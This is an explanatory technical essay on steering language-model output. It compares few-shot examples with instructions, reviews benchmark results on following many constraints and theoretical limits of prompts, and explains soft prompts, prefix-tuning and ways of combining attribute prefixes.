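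Total length can matter more than the number of examples. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) replaced randomly chosen examples with ones retrieved from problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The retrieved examples were much longer, and accuracy fell from 68.1 to 26.5 per cent. When it used fewer of them, to keep the prompt as long as before, accuracy returned to about 68 per cent. The retrieved examples were therefore no better than random ones of the same total length.

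Extra examples make a request more expensive even when they help, and few users would pay for 5,000 of them to set the tone of an email. The computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so processing ten times as many tokens takes about a hundred times as much of it.

### What a plain instruction already achieves

A prompt with examples usually contains an instruction as well, so a good result doesn't show that the examples were responsible. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, varied the two separately. They gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions, told them to reply with only the label of the right option, and counted only exact matches as correct. On one benchmark, average accuracy on the same questions was 63 per cent when the options were labelled with ordinary numerals, 42 per cent with letters and 33 per cent with Roman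 numerals.

Removing the instruction lowered accuracy by a further 11 points with Roman numerals and 2 with ordinary numerals. Adding three examples to the instruction brought no significant overall gain, but some individual results rose or fell sharply. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 27 points with letters and lost 14 with numerals.

Examples can do much more for a model that follows instructions poorly. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that take spoken input and had to answer in a prescribed format. One example raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 60 to 99 per cent in Phi-4-Multimodal and from 67 to 98 per cent in BLSP-Emo. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already at 99 per cent without examples, while Qwen2-Audio stayed at 57 per cent even with several. The examples left performance on the speech tasks themselves mostly unchanged, so they mainly helped with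 format.

Format is thus the attribute for which one example can be enough, and the better models can get it right from an instruction alone. Exact length is harder. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when given a single instruction, included required keywords 98 per cent of the time and avoided commas every time, but met a sentence count only 73 per cent of the time and a character count 62 per cent. A model can include a keyword anywhere in a text, but to meet an exact length it has to keep count until the end.

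Even with five examples in the prompt, the best of the three small models in Cheng and colleagues' tests could produce only 80 per cent of the string lengths from one to ten characters across the openings.

### Many constraints at once

Most tests of how well models meet several requirements at once have used instructions without examples. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark that asks for a business report containing up to 500 prescribed words. When asked for all 500, the best of 20 models included 68 per cent. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes three patterns in these results. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were almost flawless up to a critical number of words and then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 declined at a steady rate, and most of GPT-4o's decline came early.

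Newer models have since passed this test by including all 500 words, according to *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*, a re-run from about May 2026 by Arize, which sells monitoring software. In a harder version that asked models to include up to 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 included about 99 per cent of them, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750. In a new kind of failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

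Other tests give much lower limits for the same models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) combined up to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or making each sentence longer than the last. A program checked each constraint. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer.

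The two results are compatible because Arize measured the share of required words included, while Vasileva counted an answer as a failure if it broke a single rule. A report with 4,950 of 5,000 required words therefore scored 99 per cent in Arize's test. Required words also rarely conflict, and a model can add them one at a time, whereas limits on paragraphs, sentences and word counts apply to the whole text. In Vasileva's tests, each added constraint reduced performance on structural rules about twice as much as on rules about wording.

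Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent of each other, so the chance of a flawless answer is roughly the product of the chances for each rule. To meet seven rules half the time, a model must therefore meet each one about 91 per cent of the time. For 80 rules the figure is 99.1 per cent. Adding rules also makes each one harder to follow. Across all the models, the average success rate for a single constraint among k was close to

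72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

With eight constraints this gives 41 per cent, and the models met all eight in only 5.7 per cent of cases.

Many of the failures were near misses. If the user asks for 50 words and the model writes 48, Vasileva's program gives the text a partial score of 0.96 but still counts it as a failure. Llama-3.1-405B averaged 75 per cent on partial scores but fully met only 46 per cent of constraints. The output of such a model is usually close to what the user wants, which is enough for "about 50 words" but not for a form with a fixed limit.

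When a prompt contains many rules, changing its layout makes little difference. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their format and position in the prompt. Kutomanov reports that once there were 80 rules, practically every answer from each of the five models broke at least one, however the rules were presented. Repeating the rules can help more when they are scattered over a long conversation. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, restating up to six requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by an average of 22 percentage points, so part of the problem had been finding the requirements.

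The checking method can also hide failures. Kutomanov cites a comparison in which a language model judged that 66 per cent of answers met all ten instructions, while a program that checked the same requirements found that 21 per cent did.

Vasileva also tried three ways to raise the number of constraints the same models could handle. Asking for a plan before the answer did not help. Letting the models correct their own answers, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number by only one or two. She did not test worked examples. An example that satisfies twelve rules shows that the rules are compatible, but not which of its features the user requires, so the instruction would still have to state the rules.

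## Why do more or better examples not close the gap?

A prompt fixes the first tokens of a text, but the user wants the text that follows to have the attribute *a*. That requires sampling the reply *y* from p(y | a), whereas the model samples it from p(y | prompt). The two distributions are the same only if the prompt makes the attribute certain and conveys no other information about the reply. No fixed sequence of tokens is equivalent to the condition "no violence anywhere in the reply", so a prompt can only make such a reply more probable.

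The gap may be a difference of degree. A prompt that begins "Below is a chess game" will often produce something close to one, and a good enough prompt might make violations too rare to matter. Rejection sampling can remove the remaining violations, but it needs more samples as the failure rate rises. Some conditions are hard for every method, such as requiring a text to open with the prime factors of a very large number, because the number has to be factored first.

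### Examples that fit several rules

Suppose a user wants cheerful replies and gives the model three examples, which all happen to be short, cheerful and about dogs. The model could infer that replies should have any one of these features or any combination of them, which makes seven possible rules. These rules would lead to different replies to a question about a tax deadline. The examples fit all seven, so the model's prior strongly influences which one it follows.

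Adding more examples of the same kind can make the model favour a rule the user didn't intend. Suppose a user wants cheerful replies but gives only examples about dogs. If the model starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of "cheerful" over "cheerful and about dogs", and one cheerful reply in ten is about dogs, each example is ten times as probable under the narrower rule. Three examples then bring the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the narrower rule, and a fourth brings them to 200 to 1. A single cheerful example about tax returns would rule out the narrower rule. If the examples answered questions that were already about dogs, their topic would not favour either rule, and the odds would stay at 50 to 1 however many the user added.

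*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tests which rule models follow when the examples fit more than one. The researchers gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could mean either sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on texts for which the two features pointed to different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, to see which meaning the models had adopted.

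The base model, davinci, and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 both strongly preferred sentiment to most other features, including length and the presence of the word "food". When comparing two passages, davinci tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 relied on meaning. Neither had a clear preference when classifying toxic comments.

Si and colleagues then changed the prompts to favour the less obvious feature. The table gives the percentage of test texts on which each model followed that feature, averaged over datasets. A value of 50 means no preference.

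| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| An instruction that names the feature | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Half the examples replaced by decisive ones | 65.5 | 51.6 |

After eight decisive examples, the instruction-tuned model was still split almost evenly between the two rules, although one or two would have been enough for a learner with no preference. Explaining the examples worked better than improving them. Results also depended heavily on the feature. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, meaningful label words raised the use of genre (government documents or fiction) from 28.7 to 95.5 per cent. They lowered the use of sentence length from 27.3 to 22.8 per cent, and even explanations raised it only to 53.8. Users often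 want to control length, but these tests asked models to classify by length, not to write to a given length.

Better examples help. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with ones that pointed to a single rule, using two, four or eight at a time. The unambiguous examples gave higher accuracy on both tasks tested, and their advantage generally grew with the number of examples. A user who can think of other rules that the examples might fit should therefore vary the features that don't matter. It is harder to guard against a rule the user has not thought of.

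Which rule a model follows can also depend on accidents of training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models three sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, and one that continues the sequence answers 4. They ran tests of this kind on versions of the open model OLMo3-32B saved successively during training. Accuracy was 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

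Performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so a developer watching only those would have missed the change. Averaging five saved versions reduced the swings but did not remove them. The larger of two OLMo3 models did the arithmetic more often than the smaller one, but still switched suddenly. These were base models partway through pretraining, so later training may make the choice more stable.

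Even an unrelated example can change how a model interprets a question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model, describes an ambiguous Russian question that literally asks how long crows lay eggs for, but was meant to ask about incubation time. With no examples, the model gave the number of eggs. After one example, which asked for the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season. After two examples, it gave the incubation time. This is only one anecdote, but the second example helped only by luck, since nobody would have chosen it to clarify a question about crows.

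### What a description adds

An instruction can settle in one sentence what the examples leave open. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculated how many examples a description is worth. They used linear regression, in which the task consists of *d* unknown weights and each example gives one noisy output. A description supplies an estimate of the weights with precision *c*, the inverse of its variance, and leaves an expected squared error of d/c. If little is known beforehand, *t* examples leave an error of d/(t − d − 1). Setting the two equal gives

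t = c + d + 1

With five weights and a precision of 100, the description is worth about 106 examples.

The description is worth much less if it might belong to another task. With a 10 per cent chance of this, the same description is worth fewer than five examples on its own, however precise it is, because nothing in the prompt shows whether it applies. Examples provide that check, so after 100 of them, the doubtful description is worth about 84 more examples. An instruction can therefore narrow the task quickly, while examples can show when the instruction is wrong.

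Language models don't always use a description this well. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to estimate an average from a few numbers and a stated prior that was as informative as 36 numbers. When models answered without reasoning first, none of the five tested got a third of the possible benefit. When they reasoned first, four of six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as accurately as an ideal Bayesian. However, these prompts stated the precision as a number, and an instruction to "be cheerful" doesn't give one.

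### Things that must never happen

Examples of what to do seldom show what to avoid. Suppose a user supplies 20 polite replies to show that the model must never insult anyone. A rule that allows an insult in one reply in a hundred would also produce 20 polite replies 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰), so the examples barely distinguish it from a strict ban. The user would need about 300 polite replies for the evidence to favour the ban by 20 to 1, or about 3,000 if the alternative rule allowed an insult in one reply in a thousand.

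The user could add insulting replies marked as unacceptable, which would show the model that insults matter. But these examples cover only the kinds of insult the user thought of, and they put insults into the context. An instruction can state the ban directly, though the model may still break it occasionally. A classifier can learn from thousands of insulting replies and thousands of polite ones, which is one reason to add a learned signal.

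### Limits on the best possible prompt

Even a perfectly chosen prompt has limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved several for hard prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. Hard prompts are made of ordinary tokens, so instructions and examples both count. In their setting, the model's weights stay fixed and the same prompt precedes every query. The prompt succeeds if the model gives a high probability to one exact answer for each query. They measure failure by the loss, the negative logarithm of that probability.

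Finding the best hard prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so an efficient method that worked in every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has an efficient method. The proof turns one of these problems, 3-SAT, into a search for a prompt. In 3-SAT, the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true.

Yu and colleagues construct a transformer with one token for each variable and one for each clause. Repeating a variable's token in the prompt sets the variable to true, and leaving the token out sets it to false. The transformer gives a high probability to the next clause's token only if that clause holds. The required answer lists all the clauses, so a prompt that produces it contains a solution to the puzzle. The result holds even for a single query, but it concerns finding the best prompt for a purpose-built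 transformer. Practical search methods look only for a good prompt, and the theorem doesn't rule out finding one for an ordinary model.

A short prompt also loses influence over a long answer, because each new token takes up some of the attention. If attention were uniform, a 20-token prompt would receive 20 per cent of the weight when the whole text was 100 tokens long, and 1 per cent at 2,000 tokens. Real attention isn't uniform, but a fixed model's attention scores have an upper limit, so a short prompt can't keep its share as the number of later tokens grows without limit. Yu and colleagues proved that if the prompt's length grows no faster than the answer's length raised to some power below one, the prompt's effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero.

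This theorem has two limitations. The upper limit on attention scores can be large, so the fading may become serious only at lengths that nobody uses. The proof also compares the model with and without the prompt while keeping the earlier part of the answer the same. In practice, a prompt that makes the first paragraph cheerful also affects the second paragraph through the first. A tone can therefore last after the prompt's direct influence has faded, but the earlier paragraphs don't carry forward an instruction about how to end the text.

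Prompts much shorter than a text can't select every text of that length in any model, with or without attention, because there are too few prompts. With *T* tokens in the vocabulary, there are T^k prompts of length *k* and T^L texts of length *L*. If *T* is 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens and 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. Each prompt can give a probability above one half to at most one text, so these prompts can reliably produce at most 10⁴⁷ of the texts.

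However, nearly all of those texts are gibberish, and a user who wants a cheerful reply would accept any of a vast number of replies. A single token is enough to choose among ten degrees of formality if the model has learned what the token means. The counting limit matters more to someone who wants one exact text. A soft prompt is not subject to that limit because its vectors can take a continuous range of values, but soft prompts have other limits, even for predicting coin flips.

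### When the prompt drowns the query

Making the prompt longer creates the opposite problem, because it weakens the query's effect on the answer. Yu and colleagues proved that if the answer is longer than the query and the prompt is long enough, replacing the query with another of the same length and with the same last token hardly changes the probability of a given answer. If eight such queries have eight different correct answers, the average loss can't fall much below ln 8, or about 2.1, which is the loss of a model that gives each of the eight answers a probability of one eighth.

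The proof requires a prompt whose length is on the order of the answer's length squared, times a constant that depends on the model. For a 200-token answer, the square alone is 40,000. Models now accept prompts that long, but the constant is unknown for any real model. The small Llama model that sorted banking queries still told them apart after thousands of examples, but its answers were only category names.

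The problems of long and short prompts combine to give a more general limit. Yu and colleagues consider two queries whose required answers differ only in the last token. After a long prompt and a long shared answer, the model's predictions for the two queries are almost the same, so it can't give a high probability to both endings. Short prompts also fail, because there are only finitely many of them and some answers aren't produced by any of them. No fixed transformer can therefore reach a low loss on every such pair with prompts of polynomial length (no longer than a fixed power of the answer's length). If the answers have a maximum length, however, a transformer designed for the particular queries can produce any set of answers when given a suitable prompt.

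Yu and colleagues also tested prompts of different lengths on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The short prompt asked for a strict, step-by-step proof. The medium prompt gave each problem its own hint, which condensed the solution to its main idea in about a tenth of the length. The long prompt contained all 90 hints. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt.

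| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short instruction | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| All 90 hints | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The short instruction did not raise the scores, but it usually moved the first mistake to a later point in the answer, as the theorem about fading influence would suggest. The medium prompts contained the key to the answer, so their success is weak evidence that their length was right. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both include the right hint. With 89 irrelevant hints added, each model solved between 7 and 16 fewer problems. In one failure, a model applied a counting technique from another problem's hint to a question about logarithms.

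These results are less limiting for a system that chooses a new prompt for each query. It can supply the one relevant hint, or examples similar to the query, and the theorems about a single prompt for all queries no longer apply directly. But the system then needs a reliable way to choose the prompt, and the user loses the convenience of writing one prompt and reusing it for every query.

### Fitting a prompt to too few cases

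A developer who tries many prompts and keeps the best may find one that works only on the test cases. Yu and colleagues bound the difference between a prompt's success rate on *N* random cases and its success rate on all cases. For every prompt of up to *L* tokens at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

[√(8L ln(T+1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))] / √N

The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with the prompt's length *L*, which makes it more likely that one of them fits the sample by luck. The number of cases therefore has to grow in proportion to *L*.

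The constants make this guarantee very cautious. For a 20-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and δ = 0.05, keeping the difference below ten percentage points takes about 183,000 cases. If the developer writes one prompt before looking at the cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a single average, requires only about 185. The general bound requires more because it allows a search over every possible prompt, and a search that tries a few dozen needs far fewer cases.

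Yu and colleagues also show that the dependence on length is real by constructing a transformer in which each possible sample of cases has its own prompt. That prompt gives perfect results on its sample and fails on everything else. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a prompt of about 46 tokens is long enough to do this for 100 cases, while failing on at least 95 per cent of the whole distribution. Real models aren't designed to respond to prompts in this way, so a prompt longer than the number of cases may still generalise, but a high score on those cases isn't enough to show that it does.

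### Where examples do better than training

These limits don't imply that training on the same examples would work better. Three cheerful replies about dogs also give a classifier too little information to separate cheerfulness from the topic of dogs. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that if all the examples fit in the prompt and the model retains them, the gain from fine-tuning is at most the information that the model fails to use from the prompt. A large advantage for fine-tuning would therefore mean that the model left much of the information in its examples unused.

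In some tests, fine-tuning made worse use of information than prompting did. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities, for instance stating that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gave the description and asked the model to pick the name. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, accuracy was near zero, because the model always chose names it had seen as answers during training. With the whole dataset in the prompt, accuracy was nearly perfect.

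Examples had a smaller advantage when the facts used invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". They had a large advantage on simple syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger network of facts about 110 categories, using nonsense words so that the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In-context learning was better overall here too, but it helped little when the training data gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

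These experiments tested facts and inferences, not the style of generated text, and the main ones used a single model from 2024. But they show that a model can generalize less from fine-tuning than from having the same material in its prompt. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on formal letters might not also write formal speeches.

Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by putting the training documents in the model's context, asking it to write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and adding these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set worked much better than fine-tuning on the original set, and in many cases better than in-context learning. This approach also moved the extra computation from every later request to a single round of training.

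## How does a soft prompt work?

A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that a developer trains and places before the input of a model whose weights stay fixed. An ordinary prompt also reaches the network as a sequence of vectors, but each one must be the embedding of a token in the vocabulary. The vectors in a soft prompt can take any values, so the developer can adjust them in small steps to make the desired text more probable. The developer can also train them on far more examples than would fit in a prompt.

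### Training the vectors

Suppose a developer has several thousand messages, each with a formal reply, and wants the model to reply formally. Training has five steps:

1. Create *k* vectors, each as long as a token's embedding.
2. Place them before the embeddings of a message and its formal reply, and run the network.
3. Compute the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the reply's tokens.
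4. Calculate how the loss would change with each number in the vectors. This calculation runs back through every layer, but the developer changes only the vectors and leaves the weights alone.
5. Repeat with other messages, then save the vectors and place them before any new message.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) called this method prompt tuning in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They trained 100 vectors for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, on versions of Google's T5 model with up to 11 billion parameters. In the smaller models, starting the vectors as embeddings of the possible answers worked better than starting them at random. The smaller models also needed more than one vector, though using more than 20 added little. In the largest model, the starting point made no difference and a single vector gave strong results.

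Soft prompts don't work well with every frozen model. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in text marked by special tokens, and some mid-sized versions never learned to give a valid answer on many tasks, regardless of the soft prompt. Lester and colleagues therefore gave the models up to 100,000 steps of ordinary next-token training before tuning the prompts.

On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning the largest model tested matched fine-tuning all its weights. With a soft prompt, a T5 model also beat few-shot prompting of GPT-3, which is more than 220 times larger. However, the soft prompt had learned from whole training sets, while GPT-3 had only the examples in its prompt.

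Soft prompts also sometimes transferred better to new material than full fine-tuning did. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, prompt tuning had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 66.8 on textbook questions, compared with 54.3 for full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was slightly better on two of the six new datasets.

A developer can't check a soft prompt by reading it. When Lester and colleagues looked up the tokens closest to each trained vector, they found groups of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequence as a whole did not form a readable instruction.

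### Trained vectors in every layer

In prompt tuning, the network computes keys and values from the trained vectors at each layer, just as it does for words. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, had trained the keys and values of every layer directly. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the two methods are equivalent at the first layer. In later layers, prefix-tuning can supply keys and values that the network would not compute from any input vector. Gupta and colleagues point out that a few-shot prompt is also a kind of prefix, whose keys and values come from the text of the examples without training.

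Li and Liang used prefixes to make GPT-2 turn tables into sentences. For example, given a table with the entries "name: Starbucks" and "type: coffee shop", the model should write that Starbucks serves coffee. On restaurant descriptions, a prefix with 0.1 per cent as many parameters as the model reached a BLEU score of 69.7, compared with 68.2 for full fine-tuning. When they trained ten vectors at the input only, the score fell to 62.2. This version of GPT-2 had 345 million parameters, so the result doesn't contradict the success of input vectors in much larger models.

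Prefixes did relatively better with little training data, beating fine-tuning by an average of 2.9 BLEU points when there were 50 to 500 examples. They did slightly worse than fine-tuning at summarising news articles with BART, another model. A prefix with 2 per cent as many parameters as BART scored 36.05 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with reference texts, while fine-tuning scored 37.25.

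Training the keys and values directly was unstable, so Li and Liang trained a large network to produce them from a smaller set of numbers, then discarded the network after training. Longer prefixes improved results up to about 10 vectors for tables and 200 for summaries. Beyond that, they fitted the training data better but did slightly worse on new data.

### The effect on one attention head

Each layer has several attention heads, which carry out the attention calculation in parallel. In each head, a token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, which comes from comparing query and key. With a prefix, the weighted average also includes the trained values. Write Z_input for the sum of the exponentials over the input and Z_prefix for the sum over the prefix. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that the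 output then splits into two parts:

output = (1 − λ) · h_input + λ · h_prefix, where λ = Z_prefix / (Z_prefix + Z_input)

Here h_input is the head's output from the input alone, and h_prefix is its output from the prefix alone. The fraction λ is the prefix's share of the attention.

In the following invented case, each value is a single number instead of a vector.

| Source | Exponential of the score | Value |
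|---|---|---|
| First input token | 2 | 1.0 |
| Second input token | 6 | 0.2 |
| First prefix vector | 1 | 2.0 |
| Second prefix vector | 1 | 1.8 |

With the input alone, the head's output would be (2 × 1.0 + 6 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.4. With the prefix alone, it would be (2.0 + 1.8) / 2 = 1.9. The prefix has 2 of the 10 units of weight, so λ is 0.2 and the combined output is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.70.

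The share also depends on which token the head is updating, because each token has its own query. If another token's query matched the prefix's keys better and raised both exponentials from 1 to 16, λ would be 32/40, or 0.8, and the output would be 1.60. Training the keys therefore determines how much the prefix influences each token, while the trained values determine what it adds.

Within this head, the second input token still gets three times the weight of the first, as it would without a prefix. But the changed output affects the queries, keys and values in later layers, so the prefix can change which tokens attend to which there.

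The exponentials are always positive, so λ is never zero. A prefix would have no effect only if h_prefix equalled h_input for every possible input, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* proves that no prefix achieves this. A prefix for formality will therefore slightly alter the model's computation even on a text that was already formal. In the formula, λ also shrinks as the input gets longer, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* as one reason for the method's poor results on recent models.

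### Size and running cost

In a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, a soft prompt of 100 vectors contains 409,600 trained numbers. The largest T5 model has about 27,000 times as many weights. At four bytes per number, the soft prompt takes up 1.6 megabytes, while a full copy of that model takes up about 42 gigabytes. A developer can therefore store thousands of soft prompts alongside one model.

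Prefix-tuning needs a key and a value for each vector in each layer. If a model has 32 layers, and its keys and values are as wide as its embeddings (4,096 numbers), 100 vectors require 100 × 2 × 32 × 4,096, or about 26 million numbers. This is 64 times as many as prompt tuning requires, but well under 1 per cent of the size of a model with several billion weights.

A soft prompt can also require less computation than a long few-shot prompt. Gupta and colleagues note that attention computation grows with S² when the model reads a prompt of S tokens, and with T(S + T) when it writes T tokens. Suppose a message has 100 tokens and the reply has 200. S is 2,100 with 2,000 tokens of examples, and 200 with a soft prompt of 100 trained vectors. The few-shot prompt then takes about 110 times as much attention computation to read, and writing the reply takes about six times as much. A service that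 always uses the same examples can store their keys and values to avoid most of the reading computation, but every new token still has to attend to all of them.

A soft prompt requires training, which few-shot prompting doesn't. The 30,000 steps in Lester and colleagues' recipe process 960,000 examples, counting repeats, and each one requires a pass forwards and backwards through the whole model. That much computation makes sense for a company that answers millions of messages in one style, but not for someone who wants a single formal email.

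### One prefix for each attribute

In *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022) gave each attribute its own prefix of ten vectors and kept GPT-2 frozen. The simplest way to train such prefixes is to use positive reviews for a positive prefix and negative reviews for a negative one. But each prefix then gets no direct evidence of what to avoid. A prompt that contains only polite replies has the same weakness.

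Qian and colleagues therefore trained the prefixes together and added a second, contrastive loss. For a text *x* with attribute *y*, it is

−log [p(x | y) / Σ_y′ p(x | y′)]

where p(x | y) is the probability of the text under the prefix for *y*, and the sum runs over all the prefixes. If a positive review is three times as probable under the positive prefix as under the negative one, the fraction is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. If it is nine times as probable, the fraction is 0.9 and the loss is 0.11. Training can reduce this loss by making the review more probable under the positive prefix or less probable under the negative one. The total loss gave a weight of 0.8 to ordinary next-token prediction and 0.2 to the contrast.

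The table shows the percentage of texts that a classifier judged to have the requested attribute. The last row gives the percentage of toxic texts, so lower is better. The guiding sentences had the form "This is a negative review:".

| Attribute | Guiding sentence | Prefixes trained separately | Contrastive prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 71.6 | 65.1 | 79.9 |
| Positive sentiment | 74.4 | 75.5 | 83.3 |
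| One of 4 news topics | 69.7 | 85.5 | 91.6 |
| One of 14 general topics | 46.6 | 56.5 | 90.3 |
| Toxic texts | 62.3 | 51.7 | 21.7 |

The contrast helped most with toxicity, where the aim is to avoid something, and with the 14 topics, where each prefix had to encode what distinguished its topic from the other 13. For negative sentiment, the guiding sentence worked better than a separately trained prefix, so trained vectors are not always better than a plain prompt. The guiding sentence did not reduce toxicity, which was 57.4 per cent with no control. GPT-2 is a base model, though, and a modern instruction-tuned model would probably respond better to a request.

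Fluency fell in some cases. On the toxicity task, perplexity rose from 37 without control to 85 with contrastive prefixes. Human raters also compared four methods on sentiment. They chose text produced with contrastive prefixes as the best match for the intended sentiment slightly more often than text produced with a guiding sentence (34 against 29 per cent), but they chose the guiding sentence's text as the best written more often (38 against 22 per cent).

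The method needed little data. With 24 training texts per attribute, 81 per cent of the generated texts meant to be positive were positive, and 19 per cent of those generated for the toxicity task were toxic. Developers can also train a soft prompt with a discriminator's score instead of target texts.

In encoder-decoder models such as T5, the encoder reads the input and the decoder writes the output, and a soft prompt can go in either. *Controlled Text generation using T5 based Encoder-Decoder Soft Prompt Tuning* (Senadeera and Ive, 2022) used a T5 model with 60 million parameters to write reviews. A soft prompt in the encoder gave the right sentiment 76.9 per cent of the time, and adding one in the decoder raised this only to 78.2 per cent.

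### Combining prefixes

Suppose a user wants a negative review of a Mexican restaurant. Few datasets label both sentiment and topic, so a developer might train a separate prefix for each and use them together. The attention formula suggests this can go wrong because adding a second prefix reduces the first one's share of attention. In the worked example, the prefix had 2 of the 10 units of weight. A second prefix with 10 units would raise the total to 20 and cut the first one's share from 0.2 to 0.1. Training the prefixes separately doesn't account for this reduction.

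Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Tailor*, found that placing two soft prompts one after the other gave some control over both attributes but made the text less fluent. GPT-2 also tended to follow the soft prompt closer to the input. The second soft prompt attends to the first and occupies different positions than in training. Yang and colleagues therefore stopped the soft prompts from attending to each other and numbered each one's positions from the beginning.

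These changes solved only part of the problem, so the researchers also trained a connector, another sequence of vectors placed between the two soft prompts and the text. To train it without data labelled for both attributes, they took sentences with one label, such as Mexican food, and used a classifier to predict the sentiment. The connector also improved results for combinations that were not in the training data.

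Qian and colleagues found that the order in which they combined their prefixes made no difference, probably because prefix-tuning supplies finished keys and values, and a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. *Tailor* instead puts its vectors at the input, where the network processes them in sequence. Using both of Qian and colleagues' prefixes gave the requested topic 65 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a topic prefix alone. Training the prefixes together raised this to 73 to 77 per cent and improved control of sentiment, but more than doubled perplexity.

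Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, measured the interference by comparing the model's activations under separately trained vectors with those under vectors trained to work together. The gap grew with each layer that received vectors. To reduce the interference, they added the vectors outside the attention step and multiplied them by trained factors between 0 and 1, called gates. The table shows each method's accuracy on restaurant reviews, in per cent, when it controlled one attribute and when it controlled both.

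| Method | Sentiment alone | Sentiment combined | Topic alone | Topic combined | Perplexity combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 54.1 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| Prefix-tuning | 84.8 | 47.5 | 78.5 | 69.1 | 147.5 |
| *Tailor* | 88.8 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 68.7 | 40.3 |
| Gated vectors | 95.7 | 84.8 | 83.0 | 75.0 | 21.8 |

Once the prefixes were combined, prefix-tuning controlled sentiment no better than random guessing between the two options. Prompt tuning lost less accuracy, but it had little control over sentiment to begin with. Gates kept the text fluent and gave the highest accuracy on both attributes. But if errors in sentiment and topic were independent, only about 64 per cent of the texts would have had both the intended sentiment and the intended topic (0.848 × 0.750).

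### Prefixes for reasoning

Gupta and colleagues applied prefix-tuning to reasoning, where adding examples to a prompt soon stops helping. Their method, ReasonCACHE, trains a prefix on worked solutions. The prefix can start out as the stored keys and values of a few examples, so that training begins from an ordinary few-shot prompt and improves on it.

ReasonCACHE trained prefixes for Llama-2 on about 400,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The prefixes beat the best few-shot prompt by 44.8 percentage points on school mathematics and used 90 per cent less computation when answering. Much of the gain in score probably came from the extra data, since a prompt could hold only a tiny fraction of the solutions.

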